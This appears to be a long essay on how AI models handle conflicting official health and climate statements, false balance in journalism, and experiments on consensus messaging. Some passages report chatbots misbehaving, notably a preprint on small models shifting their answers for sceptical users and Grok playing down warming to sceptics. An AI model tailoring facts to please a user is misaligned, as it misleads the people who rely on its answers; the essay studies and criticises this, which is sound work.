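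International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in an August survey of 1,904 US adults, 55% said the pediatricians' statement was closer to their own view, 18% chose the CDC's and 27% couldn't say.

In July 2026, while the health department was seeking Senator Bill Cassidy's support for its nominee to run the CDC, it edited the CDC page to add that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called the edit a sign of good faith (Owermohle, 2026, *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website*). Three days later, a CNN interviewer pointed out that the agency still described the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based, and asked him whether this was a good-faith attempt to stop misinformation. He replied, "It is not" (Mother Jones, 2026, *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting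 Public Health Again*). Talks about further edits were continuing at the end of July (Owermohle, 2026, *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote*).

The disputed claim was still on the page around the end of September, when CBS News checked. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research into the causes of autism had produced no evidence of a link with vaccines by mid-August.

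### An assistant that reads only official pages

Nobody seems to have compared one assistant's answers before and after the CDC's change. The closest test is CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, in which a reporter sent the chatbot 37 questions. The White House launched America.gov in the autumn of 2026. It runs on Gemini and Grok and answers only from government sources.

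When a reporter asked about vaccines and autism, the assistant replied that "CDC pages currently do not all say the same thing." It quoted both versions and mentioned that officials in New York and Colorado considered the new wording inconsistent with the research. It then said it couldn't verify a single federal conclusion covering every vaccine. Each of these statements is defensible, and mentioning the state officials is useful. But a parent who wants to know whether vaccines cause autism gets a description of conflicting web pages instead of an answer. The assistant couldn't do much better, because its designers had restricted it to those conflicting sources.

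America.gov did worse on hepatitis B. In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending a shot for every newborn. A federal judge paused that change in March 2026 and restored the old recommendation, though the government has appealed. By its own description to the reporter, America.gov gives priority to the agency in charge of a program and then to the most recent official source. When asked about the shot in three ways, it followed the December page and never mentioned the court order. Preferring the newest page is reasonable when agencies update pages because the evidence or the policy has changed, but here it led to a recommendation that was no longer in force.

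This was one reporter's test of a new product, and it shows little about assistants that can read journals and foreign health agencies.

### The Department of Energy's climate report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, written by five people the energy secretary had chosen. The report accepts that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argues that the warming does less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report that month in proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

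More than 85 scientists responded in September with a review of over 400 pages, in which they accused the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting other people's research. Hausfather, for example, had shown in 2019 that past climate models predicted warming well. He complained that the five had left out this result and used one figure from the paper's supplement to cast doubt on models. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that month that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

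An assistant could get this wrong in either direction. "The US government now says climate change isn't a problem" overstates what five authors wrote, and "the report denies global warming" is false. Some of their points are respectable, such as their objection to the heavy use of an extreme emissions scenario, which Hausfather himself had made in 2020. The assistant has to check each claim separately, because a report that misuses one paper can still be right about another.

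The repeal is poor evidence about the climate. The Environmental Protection Agency completed it in February 2026, mainly on legal grounds, so the withdrawal of the finding doesn't mean that the agency's scientists found a mistake.

### Glyphosate: two bodies, two questions

Official bodies sometimes seem to contradict each other because they are answering different questions. Glyphosate, the weedkiller in the original Roundup, is the standard example. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency found it unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

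IARC rates hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while the panel rated risk, which is how likely harm is at the doses people get from food. IARC's categories reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, which is why red meat and night shifts are in the same category as glyphosate.

The risk depends heavily on the dose. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set an acceptable daily intake for glyphosate of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. If bread contained 0.1 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram, that adult would have to eat 350 kilograms of it a day to reach the limit.

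The difference between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute over glyphosate, though people often treat it as the whole explanation. EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*, which directly contradicts IARC. The two bodies used different evidence and disagreed about how to analyse tumours in rats and mice. IARC considered only publicly available studies and included research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals. EFSA focused on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers.

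Evidence on heavily exposed workers is mixed too. A 2018 study of 54,251 American pesticide applicators found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but a 2019 analysis that pooled several studies found a rate 41% higher in the most exposed groups. An assistant can therefore reassure someone worried about bread more firmly than someone who sprays fields for a living. If the user hasn't said which they are, the assistant can answer for both in two sentences.

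### Vaping: different comparisons

Vaping is far less harmful than smoking, and more harmful than doing neither. British health authorities stress the first comparison. A 2022 review for the English government concluded that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking over the short and medium term. The WHO is more concerned about children who have never smoked, and in December 2023 it urged governments to control e-cigarettes strictly.

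The WHO and Cochrane also seem to disagree about whether vaping helps people quit smoking. The WHO stated that e-cigarettes sold as consumer products had not been shown to help people quit at the population level. Cochrane's reviewers found high-certainty evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit than patches or gum do, with about four extra quitters per 100. They could both be right, because the trials give e-cigarettes to smokers who have agreed to try to quit, while anyone can buy them in shops, including smokers who continue to smoke as well as vape.

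In 2026, one person tested how assistants handle this by asking the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok ten questions about nicotine products. All four correctly answered that vaping is safer than smoking. But the tester found at least one factual inaccuracy in 28 of the 40 answers, and at least slightly misleading framing in 35. The errors mostly made the alternatives to cigarettes look worse than the evidence suggests. The assistants often answered a question about vaping and smoking by comparing vaping with using no nicotine at all. One endorsed the myth that vaping causes "popcorn lung", a rare disease of the airways.

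The tester, who was not a clinician or a tobacco researcher, asked each question once and graded every answer alone. Some of his grading is also debatable. He counted "safer, but not safe" as a needless caveat. It may be needless for someone who has smoked for 20 years, but a teenager who has never smoked needs to hear it. When a smoker asks whether to switch, the answer should start with the comparison with smoking and mention the WHO's concern about children later, if at all.

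### A procedure for conflicting authorities

These cases suggest five things an assistant should do when an official statement conflicts with the research or with another official statement.

1. Name the body. "Health authorities disagree" gives the reader nothing to look up, while "IARC and EFSA disagree" does.
2. State what the body actually claims. The energy department's authors didn't deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and IARC didn't estimate anyone's chance of getting cancer from bread.
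3. Report the evidence that the body cites. The CDC relied on reviews that had found too few studies, which a reader would never guess from "not evidence-based".
4. Compare the claim with the wider research, including what other bodies concluded from it.
5. Date the statement and check that it is still in force. Agencies reverse themselves, as several did on masks in 2020, and courts can suspend a recommendation while its page stays online.

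An assistant should still give the research finding first. If someone asks in October 2026 whether vaccines cause autism, it could answer: "No. Studies of millions of children have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. There is less research on other infant vaccines, but it hasn't found a link either. Since November 2025 the CDC has said on its website that the claim that vaccines don't cause autism is unproven, citing older reviews that found too few studies of some infant vaccines to decide. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the WHO say there is no link."

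An American parent may well come across the CDC page, so it helps to explain the conflict in advance. A parent in Denmark probably needs only the first three sentences. Some questions are about the official position itself, such as whether the CDC still recommends the newborn hepatitis B shot. The answer is then the body's current statement, and the assistant mainly has to check that statement's date and legal status.

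### Should a company's model judge public bodies?

A reasonable objection to letting an AI model contradict a government agency is that it gives a private company too much power. An agency answers to elected politicians and courts and usually has to give public reasons for its decisions, while a developer answers mainly to its owners. The developer may also be regulated by the agency its model contradicts, or want to sell to it. Regulators can also see evidence that outsiders can't, such as manufacturers' unpublished studies of glyphosate. If the model wrongly contradicts a sound agency, some people may stop listening to that agency on other subjects.

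People who want assistants to contradict today's CDC should consider that Kennedy also wants Americans to get a second opinion from AI. CBS News reports that on the day the White House launched America.gov, he praised AI as a way to "free us from medical tyranny" and from officials who tell Americans to defer to experts.

Repeating an unsupported claim is also a judgement. America.gov had no neutral way to handle two contradictory CDC pages. Quoting the newer page favours whoever edited last, while quoting both without weighing them treats them as equally well supported. Even a rule of always deferring to the agency requires someone to choose the agency, page and date. The developer has made these choices whether or not it admits to them, and users can criticise them more easily when the assistant states its reasons.

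This reply doesn't justify every departure from an official position. In the CDC case, the assistant can rely on published assessments by pediatricians, the WHO and autism researchers instead of its own reading of the studies. Under a cautious rule, it could contradict an agency only when it can cite an independent assessment that does so. Anthropic's clause on official bodies ties Claude's confidence to the evidence, so it permits more disagreement than the cautious rule would. That rule would have made an assistant slow to accept the new findings on stomach ulcers, because trials supported them before any official panel did, though the assistant could still have mentioned the trials.

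The rule also has to apply no matter who runs the agency. In March 2021, under a different administration, the CDC's director said in a television interview that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus" that causes Covid-19. The agency softened the claim within days, after scientists objected that the data didn't support it. An assistant asked about the claim that week should have attributed it to her, reported which data she was relying on, and explained that they showed fewer infections among vaccinated people but still some.

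## False balance and how much space dissent should get

When nearly all experts agree, an assistant still has to decide how much to say about the few who don't. Journalists have faced the same decision for decades, and researchers have measured how they handled it.

### How newspapers and the BBC handled it

In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Of 636 randomly chosen news stories, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, which came closest to what scientists thought. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and 6% left those doubts out.

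The Boykoffs found little false balance in 1988 and 1989, but it became common from 1990, after the issue had turned political and a small group of sceptics had started to appear regularly in the news. The earliest balanced stories are easier to excuse, because the IPCC wrote in 1990 that the warming so far could be largely natural. By 2001 the IPCC had concluded that most of the recent warming was probably due to greenhouse gases, so the same kind of story had become misleading.

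The study also found that newspapers gave equal attention to urgent, mandatory action and to cautious, voluntary measures in 78% of the relevant stories. The Boykoffs treated this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts the finding about the science but objects that the second finding confuses what scientists have found with what ought to be done. The objection is sound, because whether to make emissions cuts mandatory is partly a value judgement, and a newspaper that reports several views on it isn't misrepresenting any scientific finding.

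The 2004 figures no longer describe the press, though people still cite them as if they did. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined coverage from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 articles on the causes of climate change, 90% gave the scientific view, 6% were falsely balanced and 4% denied or played down the human role. Several conservative newspapers did significantly worse than the rest. The later sample includes letters and editorials, so the two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in results is probably too large for that to explain.

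Counting articles can miss bias in how news outlets choose what to cover. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wetts, who found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage as those calling for it.

The BBC, whose charter requires it to cover controversial subjects impartially, made a similar mistake for longer. In the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011), the geneticist Steve Jones judged the coverage very good overall, but thought that programme makers applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and so gave marginal opinions too much attention. In 2010, for example, the BBC programme *Newsnight* discussed an inquiry that had cleared the climate scientists at the University of East Anglia of dishonesty. A prominent climate change denier spoke first, last and longest, although the news was that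 the inquiry had rejected his claims.

BBC staff disagreed about the remedy. Jones suggested to Helen Boaden, the director of BBC News, that the researchers who linked stomach ulcers to bacteria should have had a hearing, but not someone who blamed ulcers on demonic possession. Boaden replied that even eccentric opinions can belong in a story. When she covered the African HIV epidemic, she mentioned that some local people blamed witchcraft, because that was part of what was happening. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier report on impartiality, thought the BBC shouldn't close down an argument while intelligent and articulate opponents remained, though it needn't give them equal time.

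These positions are closer than they look. Boaden accurately reported that people believed in witchcraft, and her story didn't need to treat witchcraft as a possible cause of HIV. An assistant can likewise report that some people believe the warming is natural. That statement is misleading only if it appears as part of the answer to what is causing the warming.

The Trust told programme makers to avoid false balance between well-established fact and opinion, without excluding critical opinion. This didn't solve the problem. Jones complained in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’* (Ponsford, 2014) that BBC News was still making the same mistakes. In 2018 Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, ruled that a BBC radio programme had broken its rules by failing to challenge false climate claims by Lord Lawson, a former chancellor. *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate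 change* (Hickman, 2018) revealed that the BBC sent its journalists written guidance that September.

The BBC's guidance *Climate Change* says journalists don't need a "denier" to balance a report, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny last Saturday's football score. They may still interview one occasionally, if the interviewer knows enough to challenge the claims. The guidance says sceptics belong in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do, and that journalists should explain whom these guests represent and whether they have any scientific authority.

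The climate scientist Ed Hawkins welcomed the guidance on preventing false balance but told Hickman that it could have been clearer about what the term covers. The guidance also overclaimed by suggesting that most climate scientists think warming could become irreversible at 2°C. Hawkins disputed that line because he knew of no such consensus.

### What false balance does to readers

A falsely balanced article matters less if readers see through it. Experiments suggest that many don't.

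Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only the claims against, one presented only the claims for, and one covered an unrelated topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

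Dixon and Clarke's analysis traced the loss of certainty to the belief that experts were divided. This fits the idea that readers use expert agreement as a shortcut when they can't judge the studies themselves. This finding is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs about experts.

In a companion experiment, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), 320 undergraduates read articles of the same four kinds. Those who read the balanced one were less certain that vaccines are safe and less inclined to have their future children vaccinated. Students' plans for children they don't yet have are a poor guide to what parents do, but the result shows that false balance damages more than readers' opinions about scientists.

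Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes a study by Megan Imundo and David Rapp, who found that false balance can also lead audiences to doubt the consensus on climate change. It made no difference who voiced the contrarian view.

False balance can mislead readers, but experiments disagree about how much, and the effect probably depends on the topic and on how the article presents the dissent. In a 2004 study by Corbett and Durfee, a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect on how certain readers thought the science was, although mentioning other studies with opposite results did. Jensen and Hurley (2012) gave people pairs of news articles on scientific controversies and found that disagreement between the articles increased uncertainty about one issue and reduced it about another.

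### How far the weight of evidence repairs the damage

The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence presentation: reporting dissent along with how much evidence and how many experts support each view. This lets a journalist mention dissenters without implying that experts are evenly split.

*The Influence of Weight-of-Evidence Strategies on Audience Perceptions* (2016) reports that showing how expert support is divided among competing claims can reduce the uncertainty that conflicting claims create. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, Imundo and Rapp found that a statement emphasising the broad expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers.

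But it doesn't remove the problem completely, even under conditions that should favour it. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave people an exact count of what the experts thought and found that two opposing comments could still distort their impression.

The first three experiments used film critics' reviews because they come with scores. Participants saw ten unnamed films, five that critics agreed were good and five that divided them. A table showed how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review, and participants estimated its overall score out of 100. Some saw only the table. Others also saw an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew that Koehler had chosen them this way.

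The extra excerpts made people slightly worse at telling the two kinds of film apart. In the first experiment, the good films scored 88.4 on average with the excerpts and 90.0 without them, while the divisive films scored about 54 either way. The standardised effects across the three experiments were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. If the excerpts had made no difference, there would be a 50% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw only the table did better than a randomly chosen person who also saw the excerpts. An effect of 0.29 raises that chance to about 58%, and an effect of 0.59 to about 66%. The largest effect came from the experiment that made people pay attention to each excerpt by rating it. Two of the three results only just reached statistical significance.

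In that third experiment, Koehler also asked how much the critics had agreed overall. The average rating fell from 3.63 with the table alone to 2.53 with the opposing excerpts, a drop of more than one standard deviation. Part of this drop may come from the wording of the questions. Koehler asked whether "the reviews" often disagreed, and someone who had just read ten pairs of opposite reviews could reasonably say yes. When Koehler showed people two typical excerpts instead, perceived agreement rose to 4.48, well above the rating with the table alone. So leaving out the extremes also made critics who were often divided look more united.

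In the next study, Koehler replaced the critics with a panel of economists. Each of the 402 participants saw one economic statement and the percentages of the panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. About 90% of the economists agreed with two of the statements, and they were divided on the other two. Adding a comment from each side again made it harder for people to distinguish agreement from division. It also made them less likely to think that the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that the number of people who saw a consensus fell by about a third.

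Koehler suggests several reasons why an exact count may not be enough. People find it hard to discount an example even when they know someone chose it for being unusual. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even though they were told that he was unusually cruel. Two opposing comments also encourage people to think of the experts as two camps, and when people sort things into two groups, their estimates tend to drift towards 50–50. Any conflict between sources can also leave a general feeling of uncertainty.

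Telling readers where the weight of evidence lies is therefore better than giving them two opposing opinions with no context. But they may still see less agreement among experts than they would if the answer said how many experts agree and left out the dissenting comment.

These experiments used news articles and tables, so they apply to assistants only by analogy. Journalists usually have to quote a dissenter's own vivid words, but an assistant can describe the dissenting view in one plain sentence and include the reason most experts reject it. This should attract less attention than a quotation.

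### What models do when the user is sceptical

A sycophantic assistant might retreat into false balance when someone writes, "I think this is all overblown, but are humans really warming the planet?"

Cheon tested for this retreat in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, models small enough for researchers to run themselves and examine internally. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about a settled fact, and others contained a common myth stated as the user's own belief. Each question had five wordings. Cheon also varied what the user revealed: nothing, concern about the issue, mild scepticism or strong scepticism. Cheon reports a total of 135,000 answers, but also reports 22,500 for each of nine combinations of model and topic, which would make 202,500, so one of these figures must be wrong.

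Cheon first had another model score the answers from 0 to 3 for false balance and for fidelity to the consensus. These scores hardly changed, however sceptical the user was. To detect smaller changes, Cheon counted phrases that assert the consensus, phrases that hedge and phrases that present two sides.

On the climate questions, none of the three models moved towards false balance. When the user went from neutral to strongly sceptical, Llama's rate of consensus-asserting phrases rose from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rose by 0.054, with a softer tone, and Mistral's hardly changed. A user who was concerned about the climate had almost no effect on any of them, so Llama and Qwen were responding to scepticism, not just to strong feelings.

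To check the phrase counts, a judge compared pairs of Llama's answers to the same question and chose the one that asserted the consensus more strongly. It chose the answer to the sceptic in 63.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The difference is real but far less dramatic than a threefold rise in certain phrases.

The shift isn't necessarily an improvement, either. Someone who doubts the consensus learns little from reading "scientists agree" three times as often. A reason to think the scientists are right would help, but phrase counts don't measure whether the answer gave one.

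Cheon also used a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's answers held steady mainly because its internal activity barely reflected the scepticism, and that this kind of steadiness might not last. Cheon tested whether the internal signal causes the change in Llama's answers, but the result was statistically inconclusive (p = 0.39).

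Longer conversations were less reassuring. Over five turns of growing scepticism about the climate, ending in open conspiracy theories, Llama's overall assertiveness barely changed (2.63 to 2.54, apparently on the 0-to-3 scale), but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 while its rebuttals of climate myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen weakened overall by 0.22, and Mistral, previously very steady, became more assertive by 0.17.

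In answers to single questions, strong scepticism strengthened Llama's rebuttals of climate myths (by 0.133) but weakened its rebuttals of vaccine myths (by 0.050). The drop for vaccine myths is small, but it affects the people most likely to act on the myth. Qwen treated the two topics about equally, so Llama's weakness isn't common to all language models.

This is one preprint, which hasn't been peer reviewed, about small models released in 2023 and 2024. It rests largely on counts of words, and the five-turn results come from a modest number of questions. Cheon leaves open whether larger commercial models behave the same way.

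In Timoneda's experiment with more recent systems, four of the six answered sceptics much as they answered other users. Grok played down the warming to sceptics. Gemma often took no position with them, which was the closest any of the six came to the retreat that Cheon was looking for.

### Grok's answers about the climate

Grok has also set fringe views beside mainstream findings without prompting from a sceptical user. In May 2025 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked it whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, Grok 3 acknowledged the findings of US science agencies, then contrasted them with claims by people who play down the risks.

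A reporter got similar answers. Grok called climate change "a serious threat with urgent aspects," said its immediacy depends on one's perspective, and later added that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water." ChatGPT and Gemini answered yes. Théo Alves Da Costa, who runs a French nonprofit that tracks climate claims, said that Grok made misleading claims about 10% of the time and that the other major models didn't.

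The comparison is harder because the question isn't purely scientific. How much warming to expect and what it will damage are matters of evidence, but "urgent" also depends on how much people care about future harm and what else they could do with the money. Grok cited Bjørn Lomborg's argument that adapting to climate change costs less than drastic emissions cuts, which is a policy argument that can belong in an answer about urgency. Grok also mentioned models that "show gradual changes over centuries, not imminent collapse", which is less useful because harm can be serious long before anything collapses. ChatGPT went too far in the other direction when it added that "urgent action is required", which is a recommendation rather than a scientific finding.

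The clearest case of false balance was Grok's answer, which treated "we're all gonna die" and "it's all a hoax" as the two sides and took a position between them. The midpoint between two slogans doesn't represent the scientific assessment, and anyone can move it by inventing a more extreme slogan.

Nobody outside xAI knows why Grok 3 answered this way. When the reporter asked, Grok replied that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral", which might amplify minority views. That reply is weak evidence, because a model can't reliably report on its own training, and xAI didn't comment. The company's instructions not to defer to mainstream authority might have contributed.

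Later versions of Grok seem to do better when the user hasn't taken a side. By November 2025, Hausfather found Grok's climate answers mostly accurate. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok 4.3's answers were close to the consensus for users who had revealed no opinion and furthest from it for sceptics.

### The case for including dissent

There are good reasons for an assistant to sometimes mention dissent on settled questions, even if doing so lowers perceived agreement among readers who see an exact count.

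Minority views are sometimes right, as was the view that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. An assistant that never mentioned such views would keep them from patients and from researchers who might test them.

Readers also notice omissions. Someone who has watched a video about solar cycles and gets an answer that doesn't mention the sun may conclude that the assistant doesn't know the argument or is hiding it. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion experiments supports answering such arguments openly. Messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more persuasive than messages that ignored it, but messages that raised it without refuting it were less persuasive. This helps explain why false balance does damage, since a falsely balanced article also leaves the objection unanswered.

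Ceri Thomas, who edited the BBC's *Today* programme, told Jones that journalists naturally want to challenge orthodoxy, and that a correct orthodoxy should be able to withstand its critics. This is mostly true among scientists over decades, but less true in a five-minute interview or a single AI answer read on a phone. Jones heard that scientists are often much worse at debating than politicians and paid pundits, and a false claim can take ten seconds to make and several minutes to correct.

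Vocal dissent does not always mean that a question is open. An industry that faces clear evidence against its product has a strong motive to pay for a counterclaim, because the best coverage it can hope for is a report that presents two sides. If an assistant gave space to every opponent with a published argument, it would reward anyone who could afford to produce such an argument.

Much of the BBC's difficulty came from having only one chance to reach its audience, because viewers can't ask a broadcaster to hear from a dissenter it left out. Users can ask an assistant what the sceptics think, so it can leave a fringe view out of its first answer without suppressing it, as long as it explains the view properly when asked.

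That protects only people who know to ask. A patient in 1988 who had never heard of the bacteria wouldn't have asked about them. An assistant therefore has to volunteer some minority views, and it is difficult to decide which ones.

### When to mention a minority view

Whether to mention a minority view should depend on the evidence for it and on what the user needs, not on how many people hold it or how loudly they argue.

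| Situation | What the assistant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about the view or assumes it | Address it directly, even if it has almost no support | "Isn't it just the sun?" |
| Specialists are still testing the view, or it has new evidence that no review has covered | Mention it without being asked, with its support | Bacteria and ulcers in 1988 |
| The user will probably meet the view in a source that looks authoritative | Mention it briefly and explain why most experts reject it | The CDC's page on vaccines and autism |
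| None of these applies | Leave it out | Solar cycles, when a pupil asks how greenhouse gases trap heat |

The table applies only to minority views. On a question like eggs and heart disease, where good studies conflict, no side is fringe, so an assistant should explain each one properly.

The last row is the riskiest, because the assistant may be wrong about what is settled, as it could easily have been about the origin of Covid-19 in 2020. An assistant should therefore leave a view out only when a formal assessment, or an equally thorough review, has found little in its favour. If nobody has examined the view that carefully, including one sentence about it does less harm than hiding a view that could be true.

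An assistant can't show how much support a minority view has by the share of words it gives that view. If 3% of experts disagreed, they would get six words of a 200-word answer. A rebuttal may also need more words than the claim it answers. Someone can claim in one short sentence that the sun is causing global warming, but explaining why it isn't takes longer. The assistant therefore has to state the level of support explicitly. "Four of 3,000 sampled papers were sceptical" is far more informative than "some scientists disagree", which is true of almost everything.

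The assistant should state the finding first, so that someone who reads only one sentence gets the right answer, and should give the reason for rejecting the minority view directly after the view itself. It should also specify what the dissenters dispute. A scientist who thinks that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2°C instead of 3°C accepts that humans are causing warming but disputes how much, and shouldn't be grouped with those who attribute it to the sun.

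An assistant should describe the claim, not the motives of the people who make it. Jones distinguished sceptics, who will change their minds when they see evidence, from denialists, who won't. The distinction is real, but an assistant can rarely tell from one message which kind of person it is talking to. Someone who asks about solar cycles, for example, may just have seen a video about them.

### A bad answer and a good one

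Suppose someone asks, "Is global warming natural?" Here is a bad answer:

> "Scientists have debated this question for many years. Many believe that greenhouse gases from human activity are the main cause, and they point to temperature records and climate models. Others emphasise natural factors such as solar cycles, and note that the climate has always changed. The topic is complex and controversial, so it's worth looking at the evidence on both sides."

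Each sentence is defensible on its own, but the answer omits which view is right and how many scientists hold it. The last sentence also leaves a member of the public to decide a question that researchers have already settled.

A good answer could be just as short:

> "No. Human activity, mainly burning coal, oil and gas, has caused essentially all of the warming since the late nineteenth century. The climate does change naturally, but the IPCC's 2021 assessment found that the sun and volcanoes had changed the temperature by no more than about 0.1°C over that period, compared with about 1.1°C from human activity. A very small number of scientists still blame the sun, but satellites have measured its output since 1978, and it hasn't risen enough to explain the warming. Scientists still disagree about how much warming further emissions will cause."

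This answer mentions the sun because the question suggests a natural cause, then gives the strongest reason against that explanation and the number of dissenters. It also acknowledges that sceptics are right that natural changes happen. The last sentence explains where the real disagreement lies, so that readers don't mistake a later news story about conflicting forecasts for evidence that scientists disagree about the cause.

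If the question were "What is causing global warming?", the assistant could leave out the two sentences about scientists who blame the sun. If the user asked for the best case that the warming is natural, the assistant should present that case fully and fairly, including the uncertainties its supporters stress, and then explain why nearly everyone who has studied it is unconvinced.

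## What telling people about expert agreement does to their beliefs

Telling people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming may persuade them that it is true, or may only change what they think scientists believe. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments to find out which. Most tested a single short message, usually that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening.

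### The gateway belief model

According to the gateway belief model, the main theory of how such messages work, the message raises people's estimate of how many experts agree. The higher estimate makes them more worried about climate change and more likely to believe that it is happening and that humans are responsible. Those changes increase their support for action. The idea is plausible because, as *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* notes, people often use expert agreement as a shortcut.

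Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans, of whom 989 saw one of ten versions of the 97% message and 115 read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after reading, on scales from 0 to 100. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points. Each one-point rise in perceived agreement was associated with rises of 0.12 points in belief that the climate is changing, 0.15 points in the share of the change that people attributed to humans, and 0.07 points in worry. People whose scores rose on these three measures also became more supportive of action.

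Even at face value, the effect shrinks quickly over the steps from the message to support for action. Multiplying the coefficients along every path gives a rise in support of about half a point out of 100.

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group loyalties affect people's views of science, argued that the data didn't support even that. In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), he pointed out that the researchers had compared the message group with the control group only on perceived agreement. The other links were correlations across the whole sample, including the people who had read about Star Wars. Such correlations could arise without the message, for example because some people give higher answers to every question the second time they are asked. When Kahan compared the two groups directly, support for action rose only 2.1 points more in the message group, and belief in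 climate change only 2.5 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The differences in worry and in the human share were significant but tiny.

In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that a chain of effects can exist even when its end result is too small to detect, and that the 2015 experiment's control group was too small to detect much. They also reported a replication with 6,301 Americans, in which the message group changed significantly more than the control group on every question. On support for action, though, the difference was only 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. So Kahan was right that the 2015 experiment hadn't shown an effect on support, but the replication shows there is probably a very small one.

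The largest international test showed a similar pattern. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) recruited 10,527 people, mostly through social media. A third saw the 97% message, a third saw that message plus the statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and a third saw neither. The table gives the standardised effects of the 97% message in both experiments.

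| Outcome | US replication | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived expert agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The US figures compare how much people's answers changed, and the international ones compare their final answers, which probably explains some of the difference between the columns. In the 27 countries, the evidence leaned slightly against any direct effect on support for action, and the sentence about a crisis added nothing. About two thirds of the participants had a university degree, and their average estimate of the agreement was already 85% before they saw any message. A less educated sample might have had more to learn.

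*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message about expert agreement raised people's estimates of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the scientific finding by 0.12. If one person were picked at random from those who saw the message and another from those who didn't, the first would give the higher estimate of agreement about 65% of the time, but would believe the finding more strongly only about 53% of the time.

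There have been too few experiments on consensus messages about vaccines to draw a conclusion, and their results conflict. In the 2015 experiment *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, a consensus message lowered belief in a link between vaccines and autism by 0.55 standard deviations, but the control group had only 43 people. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (Czarnek and Kossowska, 2024) reports a survey and two experiments on Covid-19 vaccines in Poland. Among the 699 adults surveyed, perceived agreement among scientists correlated at about 0.7 with belief that the vaccines work. In the experiments, consensus messages raised perceived agreement but had no significant effect on attitudes to the vaccines or intentions to get one.

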